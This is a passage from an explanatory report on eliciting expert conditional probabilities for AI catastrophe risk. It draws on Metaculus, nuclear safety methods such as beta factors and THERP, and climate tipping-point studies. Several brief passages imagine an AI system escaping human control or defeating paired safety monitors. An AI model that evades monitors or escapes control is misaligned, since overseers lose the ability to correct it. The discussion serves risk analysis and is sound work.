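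In Metaculus's launch example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus points out that the pair reveals a disagreement about the link between the two events that two people's standalone probabilities could hide.

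The 12-point gap applies when the condition is observed, so it doesn't show what would happen to Alphabet if somebody deliberately raised Bing's share. Metaculus suggests some pairs in which a third factor drives both events.

The outcome of one pair of conditional forecasts can't show whether the gap between them was right, because Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. If Bing falls short of 5%, someone who answered 56% if it reaches 5% and 44% if it doesn't gets the same score as someone who answered 44% to both, although only the first believed in a link. Over many pairs, an analyst can compare how often the child events happened with and without their parents, but this requires enough cases of each.

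Accuracy is much harder to test when the condition is rare. Suppose the parent event in each pair, such as the confirmed theft of a leading model, has a 10% chance of happening. The analyst would need about 200 pairs to score 20 of an AI expert's answers that assume the parent happened. The expert also has little reason to think carefully about those answers, since nine times out of ten they won't be scored. Near-term tests work better with conditions that have a roughly even chance, such as a particular company delaying its next model.

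The problem can't be fixed for the catastrophes themselves. If loss of control has not happened by the end of 2050, the analyst can never score the experts' estimates of misuse given loss of control, and can score their estimates of misuse without loss of control only decades too late to help choose the experts.

Randomised experiments let researchers check predictions both with and without a condition. Suppose researchers add a monitoring system, meant to stop models from evading controls, to a random half of their test runs. Experts predict how often users will obtain harmful help with the monitor and without it. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the monitor's effect, which is closer to a forecast where the condition is imposed rather than observed. However, effects in a test may differ from those in the world.

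### Seed questions from existing data

The analyst can also take seed questions from data that experts haven't seen. For example, the analyst could ask, "Of the AI models that scored above the median on this hacking test, what share also scored above the median on this biology test?" Because the data cover many models, the analyst can directly score experts' estimates of how the two results are related.

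Rongen and colleagues advise choosing seed questions as close as possible to the real ones. The rainfall study is a good example, since many of its seed questions concerned showers from 1975 to 2013 and the matching real questions differed only in covering 2015 to 2053. An analyst could similarly ask experts about recorded AI incidents and then about future ones, but going from incidents to catastrophes is a much larger step than going from past rain to future rain.

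Links between ordinary events can be a poor guide even to larger events of the same kind. At the De Bilt weather station, the correlation between how long a shower lasted and how much rain it brought dropped from 0.69 in 1951–1980 to 0.64 in 1981–2013. Over the same periods, the chance that one of the longest 5% of showers was also among the heaviest 5% rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. An expert who knew only that the correlation had dropped would probably have expected this chance to drop too.

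### Agreement between groups

When outcomes are unavailable, agreement between different groups can partly test their accuracy. If loss-of-control researchers and biosecurity researchers give similar conditional probabilities for similar reasons, their answers are less likely to reflect loyalty to their own fields. But both groups may have read the same papers or left out the same possibility.

The rainfall study shows how experts can share an error. Only about 0.2% of showers shorter than the median were among the heaviest 5%. All eight experts overestimated this figure, and their average answer was about 1.5%. An analyst without the data might have been wrongly reassured by their agreement.

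Disagreement is often more useful, because the groups' written reasons may reveal a causal path that one of them left out.

### What a good near-term score would show

An expert who does well on many near-term conditional questions probably understands the questions, adjusts by about the right amount for each condition, and knows the current state of AI. Someone who regularly confused P(A | B) with P(B | A) would be unlikely to do well. Good results are therefore a reason to trust an expert's handling of conditional questions, but a short test gives weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 30% chance, while another answers 50% every time. The better forecaster will have the worse Brier score 15% of the time and tie another 20%. The same number of real AI questions would give even weaker evidence, because one year of unusually fast progress could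 decide many of them in the same direction.

A high score is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting situations that have never occurred. Someone could forecast thefts, lawsuits and product delays very well from past frequencies but have no idea whether a dictator could still take power after an AI system had escaped human control. A good record under observed conditions doesn't establish skill at predicting the effects of prevention either.

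Near-term scores are therefore better for identifying experts who do very badly than for setting precise weights. The Meuse study supports this, since weighting made a difference only when the panel included a poor judge. The analyst can report the equal-weight average of all the experts and the average without those who failed the test. If the two lead to different decisions, the choice between them depends on how well skill at judging ordinary events carries over to catastrophes, which near-term scores cannot measure.

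## How nuclear safety handles linked failures

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem half a century ago. Regulators wanted to know how likely a reactor core was to melt, but no large commercial reactor had yet suffered a meltdown, so they had no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood. Engineers had some records for the pumps, valves and switches that would have to fail first. Combining those records was difficult because the parts of a reactor do not fail independently.

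### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. At each safety system, the tree splits into a branch where the system works and one where it fails. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything before it, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 10,000, both happen together about once in ten million years.

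A fault tree starts with a failure, such as "no water reaches the core", and breaks it down into combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, joined by "and" or "or". If either of two pumps can supply enough water, the supply fails when pump 1 and pump 2 both fail. If both pumps draw on one tank, the supply also fails when the tank is empty. Drawing the tree can therefore reveal a common cause before anyone estimates a probability.

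According to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the logic is sound, but a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths, and analysts have to leave most of them out. Yes-or-no branches also fit some events badly, because a valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire can be small or large.

### Why a second pump helps less than expected

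Suppose a pump fails one time in 1,000 when operators need it. Two independent pumps would both fail once in a million demands. But the same mechanic may have serviced both pumps wrongly, or the same flood may reach them. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a pump's failures that come from such shared causes and disable every pump. If p is the failure probability of one pump, the probability that both fail is

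P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With β at 10%, meaning the pumps share a tenth of their failures, the probability of losing both pumps is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about once in 10,000 demands. That is about a hundred times higher than if the pumps failed independently.

| Pumps that must all fail | If independent | If 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
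| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

A third pump of the same kind adds almost no protection. Engineers can do more by reducing β, for example by buying pumps from different makers or putting them in separate rooms. In this example, the probability that the second pump fails given that the first has failed is 10.08%, almost exactly β, so asking an expert for a beta factor amounts to asking for that conditional probability.

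Shared causes also remove warnings. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1%, then for every accident the first failure will happen about 10,000 times, and the first two together about 100 times. Lewis and colleagues point out that engineers can learn a lot from such partial failures. But a common cause can produce all three failures the first time it occurs.

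The textbook chapter *Common Cause Failures* describes four methods, of which the beta factor is the simplest. The others include separate numbers for causes that disable some of the pumps but not all. Whichever method analysts use, they have to avoid counting a cause twice. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) limits these factors to links that the fault and event trees do not already show. If the shared tank is in the tree, it should not also be counted in β. The same applies to a race between developers in a model of AI failures.

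### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine directed the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale use of these methods. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials had wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. The 1975 study's treatment of shared causes became one of its most disputed parts.

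Rasmussen's team calculated one failure probability that was surely too low and another that was meant to be high, then took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In one example, they estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. Each rod failed about one time in 10,000. For the low figure, the team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives one in a trillion. For the high figure, they assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean is one in a billion.

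The low figure was absurd and pulled the answer down by a factor of a thousand. An ordinary average of the same two figures would have been about one in two million. There was also no reason to think that the truth lay midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study at the NRC's request, wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They also describe an estimate based on experience. Inspectors once found a shutdown system out of order during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. If tests are monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the probability that the system is out of order when needed is about 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the study's estimate for the whole system. The gap is much smaller than the control-rod calculation might suggest,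 though a single failure is weak evidence.

When data are this scarce, Lewis and colleagues prefer upper and lower limits to a single number, provided the limits are narrow enough to be useful. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the overall probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Its treatment of common causes may have made the estimate too low, while cautious assumptions elsewhere and the omission of operators' ability to improvise raised it. They were sure only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US electricity companies fund, disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study more likely overstated the risk than understated it, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four.

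The NRC responded by withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after operators misread a small loss of coolant. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident revived interest in the method. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history named after the study's report number, writes that the method now has a major role in regulation.

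### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through cables and disabled safety systems that engineers had counted as independent. Builders had broken the rules for separating the cables of backup systems. Operators kept the core covered with water, partly by using a pump meant for another purpose, and repaired the valves they needed in time.

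Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire. The other four failed together after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. But Rasmussen's team later treated that failure time as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that the four valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues compare the calculation to observing that a car went 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

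If one of the four valves lacked air, the others were certain to lack it too, so knowing the cause would have completely changed the conditional probability. A second air tank would have removed this link.

### Counting shared failures

After the study, engineers began to count common-cause failures instead of guessing how often they happen. *Common Cause Failures*, a reading list from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, includes guides from 1989, 1992, 1998 and 2007. The NRC built a database of these failures, and in the 1990s several countries began to pool their records through the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange.

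Suppose a database contains 200 failure events at plants with two pumps. One pump failed in 190 of these events, and both failed in the other ten. The alpha factor method uses the fraction of events in which both pumps failed, which here is 5%. The beta factor is the fraction of all pump failures that occurred in those shared events. There were 210 pump failures, 20 of them in shared events, so β is about 9.5%. Analysts who confuse the two definitions will be wrong by almost a factor of two.

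These counts still involve judgement, because analysts must decide from each report whether the pumps failed from the same cause and whether that cause could occur at the plant they are studying. They should give a shared failure less weight if the plant has changed its maintenance since then. Using a ratio from other plants also assumes that shared causes make up a similar fraction of failures everywhere.

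Records of linked failures are scarce even in the nuclear industry. One report for the NRC calls the data "extremely sparse" and compares estimation methods on simulated failures because there were too few real ones. For very reliable parts, such as batteries, the NRC has considered having plant owners review potential failures as well as actual ones, to see whether the same cause could disable several parts. AI developers could review their near misses in the same way.

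### The Fukushima flood

Records of pump and generator failures do not cover every shared cause. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the plant, whose designers had prepared for about six. Water flooded generators and electrical panels, only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept running, and three reactor cores melted.

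If each generator had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing 12 at once would be less than one in a trillion. A beta factor from routine maintenance records would raise that estimate enormously, but it would not account for how often a large wave reaches the site. Analysts have to model the tsunami as a separate event and estimate each generator's chance of failing at a given wave height.

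Lewis and colleagues had recommended something similar in 1978. They thought the main protection against common causes had to come from dealing with the events that start them, including fires, earthquakes, human error and tsunamis. But listing tsunamis as a hazard was not enough to protect Fukushima, where the estimate of how high the water could rise was far too low. The flood also hit several reactors at once, a possibility that analysts miss if they study each reactor separately.

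### The THERP rule for human error

One mistake by an operator can make the next more likely, for instance because the operator has misunderstood what is wrong. Reactor analysts often handle this with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out its rule for two tasks in a row. If A is an error in the first task and B an error in the second, then

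P(B | A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

Here P(B) is the probability of the second error if the operator did that task in isolation. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, and the level sets K. The last column assumes that both tasks have an error probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | K | P(B \| A) | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| High | 1 | 0.505 | About 1 in 200 |
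| Moderate | 6 | 0.151 | About 1 in 660 |
| Low | 19 | 0.060 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Zero | Infinite | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the rule, the first error makes the second certain in a fraction 1/(K + 1) of cases and has no effect in the rest. Even low dependence, for which that fraction is one in 20, makes the second error six times as likely in the table and about 50 times as likely if P(B) is 0.001.

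Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person checking their own tax return. If the person immediately re-adds a column of figures in the same direction, dependence is high. If they add it in the opposite direction, dependence is low, though they may still misread the same badly written digit. If they wait a day, the arithmetic is essentially independent, but they will probably misinterpret an ambiguous instruction the same way as before.

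The handbook advises analysts choosing among the low, moderate and high levels to consider how close the tasks are in time, space and purpose, and how similar the workers are, and to pick the higher level when in doubt. It gives no firm rules, so two analysts can follow this advice and still disagree. If one picks low and the other high, the conditional probabilities they take from the table differ by a factor of eight.

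The numbers behind the levels have little support either. Swain and Guttmann first tried a scale on which the three middle levels were about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from independence to certainty. They dropped it because even low dependence raised the chance of two errors more than they thought realistic. They called the replacement values interim and told analysts to use real data instead when they had any. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades.

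Yang and Park estimate the dependence between pairs of tasks from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. On a scale from 0% (the tasks are independent) to 100% (failing the first task guarantees failing the second), the eight pairs they present range from 20% to 100%, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's middle levels. But each estimate comes from 12 to 16 students, only one or two of whom failed both tasks. Yang and Park also assume that a student would fail any task in isolation one time in 1,000, a figure they take from another method. For one pair, a quarter of the students who failed the first task also failed the second, which Yang and Park count as 25% dependence. But if students fail the second task a quarter of the time regardless of how they do on the first, the two tasks are independent.

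Practitioners also disagree about how often to assume dependence. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a guide to another method for estimating human error, says analysts should not expect to assume dependence often and warns against overusing it. Other analysts set a minimum probability for several errors in a row because they distrust very small results. Under newer NRC guidance, analysts identify how two errors are related before calculating any probability. They then work out how the first error would change the conditions for the second, such as by leaving less time, and estimate the second error's probability under those conditions. This resembles asking AI experts for their reasons before asking for probabilities.

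Swain and Guttmann did not always use their five levels. In one example, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1% chance of setting up the equipment wrongly. They judged that a technician who had done so would adjust the first instrument without suspicion, but would have a 90% chance of noticing the problem when the second also seemed to need adjusting. A technician who missed it then would also miss it at the third. The chance of miscalibrating all three is therefore 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000. If each instrument had an independent 1% chance of miscalibration, the chance would be one in a million.

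They then separated small setup errors from large ones, which a technician would notice more easily. If half the errors are large and only one in 1,000 of those escapes notice, this more precise description of the shared cause halves the estimated chance of miscalibrating all three, to about one in 2,000.

### The US–European accident studies

Human error and equipment failure determine whether a reactor releases radioactive material. In the 1990s, the NRC and the European Commission jointly studied what would happen after a release. The NRC's computer program, MACCS, and the Commission's, COSYMA, estimated the doses, illnesses and deaths a release would cause. To find out how uncertain these estimates were, the two organizations consulted panels of American and European specialists, often about eight to a panel. The panels covered how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle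 on the ground and move through food, what doses people would receive, and how their health would be affected.

The organisers asked experts about quantities that somebody could in principle measure, such as the concentration of a substance at a given distance downwind. They did not ask about the programs' internal parameters, because an expert might not accept the equations that contained them. For each quantity, the experts gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles that the Classical Model uses.

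For dependence, the studies used conditional exceedance questions, which ask how likely one quantity is to exceed a certain value if another has exceeded its own. With medians as the values, a question about food might have this form:

> Suppose someone measures how much caesium passes from grass into beef, and the result is above your median estimate. What is the probability that the figure for lamb is also above your median estimate?

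As with other questions about medians, an answer of 50% means independence. The expert does not need to know what a correlation is. Werner and colleagues list a 1996 paper by Roger Cooke and Bernd Kraan, who worked on the method, among the first studies to elicit dependence.

Such answers can greatly change the estimate for a severe outcome. Suppose a dose is proportional to two uncertain quantities, each with a 95% value ten times its median. If the quantities are independent and have log-normal distributions, the 95% value for the dose is 26 times its median. If an expert instead answers 80% to the exceedance question, and a Gaussian copula describes the link, the 95% value is 80 times the median. The median dose is the same in both cases, so a planner could ignore the link when preparing for typical accidents, but ignoring it when preparing for severe ones would underestimate the dose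 by a factor of three.

Dependence also arose when analysts converted the experts' answers into inputs for the programs. The programs calculate a plume's width as a × distance^b, so the analysts had to find values of a and b that reproduced the experts' widths. Suppose an expert's 95% value is twice the median at both 1 km and 10 km, and that the two widths are independent. A high value of a then tends to go with a low value of b. If an analyst draws a and b independently, the 95% value at 10 km becomes 3.3 times the median instead of twice. Treating inputs as independent can therefore overstate uncertainty as well as understate it.

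### Which methods need failure records

Beta factors and similar parameters depend most on failure records, so they are the hardest to apply to AI catastrophes. They are easier to apply to AI safeguards, which developers can test thousands of times. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 100 of 10,000 test attacks, and 40 of the attacks get past both. The second monitor then misses 40% of the attacks that the first misses, and together they miss 0.4% of all attacks. If their failures were independent, they would together miss about 0.01%. This measures the dependence only for the attacks in the test. Real attackers, or a model trying to escape control, might search for methods that defeat both monitors.

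Analysts can build fault and event trees without a record of the final catastrophe, but they need to understand how the system works. Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. Reactor engineers have blueprints, but nobody has a comparable plan of a trained model, or of how governments would respond if one escaped. AI analysts are therefore more likely to leave out an important path to catastrophe.

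THERP needs no records either, because Swain and Guttmann chose its numbers, but this also means there is no evidence that the numbers suit AI. Applying them to standalone probabilities can also produce contradictions. If loss of control has a 20% probability and misuse has 10%, "high" dependence gives a 55% chance of misuse given loss of control, but that chance cannot exceed 50%. It is safer to ask for the conditional probability directly, as Swain and Guttmann did with the technician.

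Conditional exceedance questions rely on judgement, so an AI panel could use them for measurable quantities, such as the number of model thefts and serious cyberattacks in a year. For catastrophes that either happen or don't, the panel would ask ordinary conditional questions instead.

The quality of the answers still depends on experience. Lewis and colleagues defend the use of expert judgement in the Reactor Safety Study by noting that bettors' odds on horse races match the results remarkably well over time, but bettors have seen many races. The study's experts judged individual steps, many of them familiar, and none gave a personal probability for a meltdown as a whole. Lewis and colleagues were most concerned about steps nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. They wanted analysts to identify these steps clearly and treat any result that depended on them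 with extra caution. In a model of AI catastrophe, the theft of an AI model may be similar enough to past events for security experts to judge, but any estimate of what an AI system would do after escaping human control needs that kind of warning.

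## How climate and environmental studies elicited dependence

Climate scientists also have to judge changes with no precedent in modern records, such as the Greenland ice sheet melting away or half the Amazon rainforest turning into savannah. Computer models of such changes leave out important processes. Two groups of researchers have therefore asked experts how the changes depend on each other. One group asked about events that either happen or don't, and the other asked about how much ice would melt.

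### Five climate tipping events

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change in conditions, such as slightly more warming, causes a disproportionately large change in part of the climate. Between October 2005 and April 2006, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, consulted 52 scientists about such changes. Nine declined to give any probabilities. The main results come from the other 43 and concern five events:

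- The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north, largely shuts down.
- The Greenland ice sheet melts until the island is mostly free of ice.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet breaks up and leaves an archipelago.
- At least half of the Amazon rainforest becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.
- The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño conditions, with unusually warm surface water in the east.

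An ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, so the scientists estimated the chance that each event would be triggered, meaning that it would start or become inevitable. They did this for three ranges of warming through 2200: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C and more than 4 °C above the temperature in 2000. For the Amazon, the researchers told them to assume that people would clear no more than a fifth of the forest, which kept deforestation out of the estimate. The researchers changed the definition of the El Niño event late in the process and had to leave out one expert who had answered only under the original definition.

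Each scientist chose which events to assess, and 10 to 16 scientists gave probabilities for each event. In 21% of responses, scientists took the option of giving no probability, for example because they thought the models were inconclusive. A panel on AI failures could offer the same option, since an expert who has to answer every question may give a meaningless number.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

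Because the evidence was poor, Kriegler and colleagues asked experts for a lower and an upper probability instead of one figure, with a range of 0% to 100% representing complete ignorance. They interpret these as prices for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. An expert whose range is 10% to 60% would buy the bet for up to 10 cents, sell it for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

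The ends of such a range are a lower and an upper price for a bet, and they affect decisions because the expert won't bet at prices between them. The range is not a confidence interval, so the expert is not claiming a 90% chance that some true probability lies inside it. Kriegler and colleagues point out that a person who spread their belief over many possible probabilities in that way would bet exactly like someone who held the average, so the extra detail would make no difference to a decision.

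In the questionnaire, experts first decided whether triggering the event was more or less likely than not triggering it. They then ruled out the verbal labels, such as "very unlikely", that did not fit their view, and finally gave cautious lower and upper figures for the range. Software checked the answers for basic consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

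A third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. The lower figure was zero in 71% of cases for the least warming, but in only 10% for the most. The researchers argue that ranges reduce people's possible tendency to think an event more likely just because they were asked about it, since an expert can show concern with a high upper figure and doubt with a lower figure of zero. Ranges don't address another possible bias that the researchers acknowledge, which is that scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part.

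### Asking how one event changes another

Five events make 20 ordered pairs. For each pair, the experts said whether knowing that the first event was already under way would raise, lower or not affect their estimate of the probability that the second would be triggered later. They could also say that it might raise or lower it. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 of the 20 pairs, and in seven of those 12 the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely.

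Experts who had given a probability for the second event then gave the lowest and highest factors by which the first event would change it. For example, they judged that the break-up of West Antarctica would multiply the probability of triggering the melt of Greenland by a factor of one to two. It helps to ask for the direction of the effect before its size, because many experts know only the direction.

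Kriegler and colleagues treated disagreement about the size of an effect differently from disagreement about its direction. For each link, they used a range that covered all the factors given by experts who agreed with the majority on direction, and extended it if necessary to include "no effect". They reported how many experts took each view of the direction, but left the minority's factors out of the range. Only one or two experts could describe how an El Niño shift would affect West Antarctica, or how the Atlantic circulation would affect the Amazon, so those links had little support.

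The researchers asked for a single factor per link, to apply at every level of warming, because they wanted to keep the questionnaire short. But they recognise that the factor should depend on how likely the second event already is.

It is also unclear whether the experts treated the first event as a cause or as evidence. "Knowing that" the event is under way suggests evidence, yet Kriegler and colleagues describe the answers as cause-and-effect relationships. The two readings can lead to different estimates even at a fixed level of warming. News that Greenland had begun to melt irreversibly would suggest that ice sheets are more sensitive to heat than scientists thought, so an expert might raise the estimate for West Antarctica without believing that either ice sheet affects the other.

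An expert's standalone probability for one event can already account for its dependence on another. Under the strongest warming, most estimates for the Amazon were above 50%. The one exception came from an expert who thought lasting El Niño conditions, which tend to dry out the forest, were unlikely. The other experts' estimates presumably already included some risk from El Niño. A modeller who treated those estimates as the risk without El Niño, and then multiplied them by the El Niño factor, would count the El Niño risk twice.

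### A lower bound on the total

Kriegler and colleagues combined the ranges and factors to find the lowest probability of triggering at least one of the five events. For each event, they used the answers of scientists who had rated themselves most expert on it.

| Warming above the level in 2000 | Equal weights | Weights free to vary by 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
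| More than 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The last column shows the lowest possible result when each expert's weight can range from zero to double an equal share and the weights still add up to 100%. This amounts to averaging only the less worried half of the experts on each event. A lower bound of 56% under these conditions is strong evidence that these experts, as a group, did not regard tipping as a remote possibility. All the upper bounds were 100% except one of 86%, so they were almost useless.

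Averages can also hide why experts disagree. On El Niño, two experts relied on a comparison of all the climate models, which showed no consistent trend. Others gave more weight to the models that best reproduced today's Pacific, some of which predicted a shift. A reader who saw only the pooled range would not know that the experts disagreed about which models to trust.

The same arithmetic works for AI scenarios. Suppose an expert gives loss of control and misuse a 5% to 20% chance each, and says that loss of control would make misuse one to three times as likely as its standalone probability. If a and b are the standalone probabilities and r is the factor, then

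P(at least one) = a + b − r × a × b

The probability of misuse, loss of control or both is between about 9% and 36%. The low end combines the lowest probabilities with the strongest link (5% + 5% − 0.75%), and the high end combines the highest probabilities with no link. Without the expert's view of the link, the range would be 5% to 40%. If loss of control does not happen, the probability of misuse is between 2.5% and 20%.

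A government that would halt a project at a 15% risk of catastrophe can't decide from the range alone, because 15% lies inside it. A single number would have allowed a decision but hidden the expert's doubt. The analyst can instead find out which input would have to change to move the whole range above or below 15%, and ask the expert more about that input.

### What later models did with the links

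Later studies have continued to use the factors from 2009. Lam and Majszak, two philosophers of science, observe in their review *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (2022) that papers on interacting tipping points very often rely on one of a few elicitations. Their examples include a 2016 study of climate policy with five interacting tipping points and a 2021 study of domino effects. Each drew on the work of Kriegler and colleagues or its companion paper.

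Some modellers changed what the experts' answers meant. Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, point out that the experts gave factors that multiply a probability, whereas several later models add a push from one part of the climate to the equation for another. A factor of two raises a probability from 5% to 10%, or from 30% to 60%. The effect of a fixed push depends on how close the second part already is to its threshold, so the same push could make no difference or make tipping certain.

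Bara and colleagues instead treat each part of the climate as either healthy or degraded, and let the failure of one raise or lower the chance that another fails. Their model covers eight tipping elements and El Niño, with links from a more recent review. They find that the links mostly destabilise the climate, and that the effect is most noticeable after 2100. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller, Högner and colleagues, 2024) models four linked elements and puts the risk of tipping by 2300 at 45% if countries follow the policies of 2020 until the end of this century. Links can also protect an element. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool Greenland, which may be one reason the model gives Greenland a lower risk than West Antarctica.

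Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Tipping points and cascading transitions* and conclude that interactions can substantially increase the overall risk. But models that take their links from the same experts are not independent evidence that the links are real. If the experts in 2005 overestimated a link, every model calibrated to their estimate will overestimate the chance of a cascade, and agreement between those models would create false confidence.

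There is also little else to test the links against. Lam and Majszak explain that climate models may lack the feedbacks that cause tipping, and that the observations used to tune them may contain no examples of it. The judgements also go out of date. By the time Kriegler and colleagues published, a new finding about the stability of ice sheets where they begin to float had cast doubt on one mechanism linking Greenland and West Antarctica. AI also changes much faster than ice sheets, so anyone who reuses an elicitation of AI risks should check when the experts answered and what they knew at the time.

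### Nine quantities and 36 pairs

The second study had more evidence behind it. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two-day workshops in Washington and near London in early 2018, with 22 glaciologists in total. The experts judged three processes on each of the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets: snow accumulation, which lowers sea level, and meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the ocean, which raise it. They gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each process's contribution to sea level by several dates, assuming warming of either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100.

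The experts also answered 16 seed questions about glaciology, and the researchers used the answers to weight the experts with the Classical Model. Eight experts received some weight, and two of them together received more than half of the total.

Bamber and colleagues reduced the 36 possible pairs of their nine quantities to ten pairs plus three links between the ice sheets. They chose those they thought largest and most relevant, and assumed no direct link between the rest. They asked about dependence only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and applied the answers to every other date and to the 2 °C case. This saved the experts a lot of work, but the links may well be different with less warming.

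Definitions caused problems even in this established field. One expert understood the three processes differently from the others and another misread the baseline, so the researchers left out the affected answers. Four experts also counted all the ice discharged into the sea, including ice that already displaces water and so doesn't raise sea level. One of the four had a large weight, and the researchers had to convert that expert's answers with an ice-sheet model. They discovered this only during the second workshop, though a trial session might have revealed it earlier.

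### Tail dependence and copulas

The glaciologists answered two questions about each pair. The first was the median question from the nuclear studies. The second replaced the median with the 95th percentile, for example:

> Suppose that runoff from Greenland turns out to be above your 95th percentile. What is the probability that discharge from Greenland is above your 95th percentile too?

If the two are independent, the answer is 5%. A higher answer suggests tail dependence, which the first question can miss. The experts' briefing illustrated this with two glaciers in Greenland, more than 1,200 km apart. Ordinarily, each glacier's ice loss depends on local weather, so the two losses may be almost unrelated. But an enormous loss from one would be a sign of large-scale warming, which would probably affect the other too.

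The analysts used copulas to turn the two answers into a joint distribution. In this method, the analyst first replaces every value with its percentile in the expert's distribution. The copula gives the probability of each combination of percentiles, such as runoff and discharge both being above their 95th percentiles. The analyst then converts the percentiles back into millimetres of sea level. This method keeps the expert's view of each quantity separate from their view of how the quantities vary together.

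If C(p, p) is the probability that both quantities fall below their percentile p, the copula implies this answer to the expert's question:

P(Y above p | X above p) = (1 − 2p + C(p, p)) / (1 − p)

For instance, if C(0.95, 0.95) is 0.925, the answer at the 95th percentile is 0.025 / 0.05, or 50%. The analyst looks for a copula that matches the expert's answers at both the median and the 95th percentile.

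The choice of copula matters most at the extremes. The Gaussian and Gumbel copulas below both match an expert who answers 70% at the median:

| If one quantity exceeds its | Independent | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 31% | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 19% | 48% |

Each figure is the probability that one quantity exceeds a given percentile when the other does. As the percentile rises, this probability keeps falling towards zero with the Gaussian copula but settles near 48% with the Gumbel copula. An analyst who asked only the median question and used a Gaussian copula, the usual choice in commercial software, would assume without asking that the dependence weakens in extreme cases.

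### Verbal answers and impossible fits

Some glaciologists gave probabilities and others preferred words. When Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the elicitation, they translated every answer into seven categories:

| Category | Above the median | Above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% |
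| Positive | 70% | 50% |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% |
| Independent | 50% | 5% |
| Weak negative | 40% | 3% |
| Negative | 30% | 2% |
| Strong negative | 20% | 1% |

An expert could choose different categories for the two columns. The steps in the last column are very uneven. Moving from "independent" to "weak positive" makes a joint extreme six times as likely, and an expert who says "weak" may not mean an increase that large. For the questions that matter most to a decision, asking for the number would be safer.

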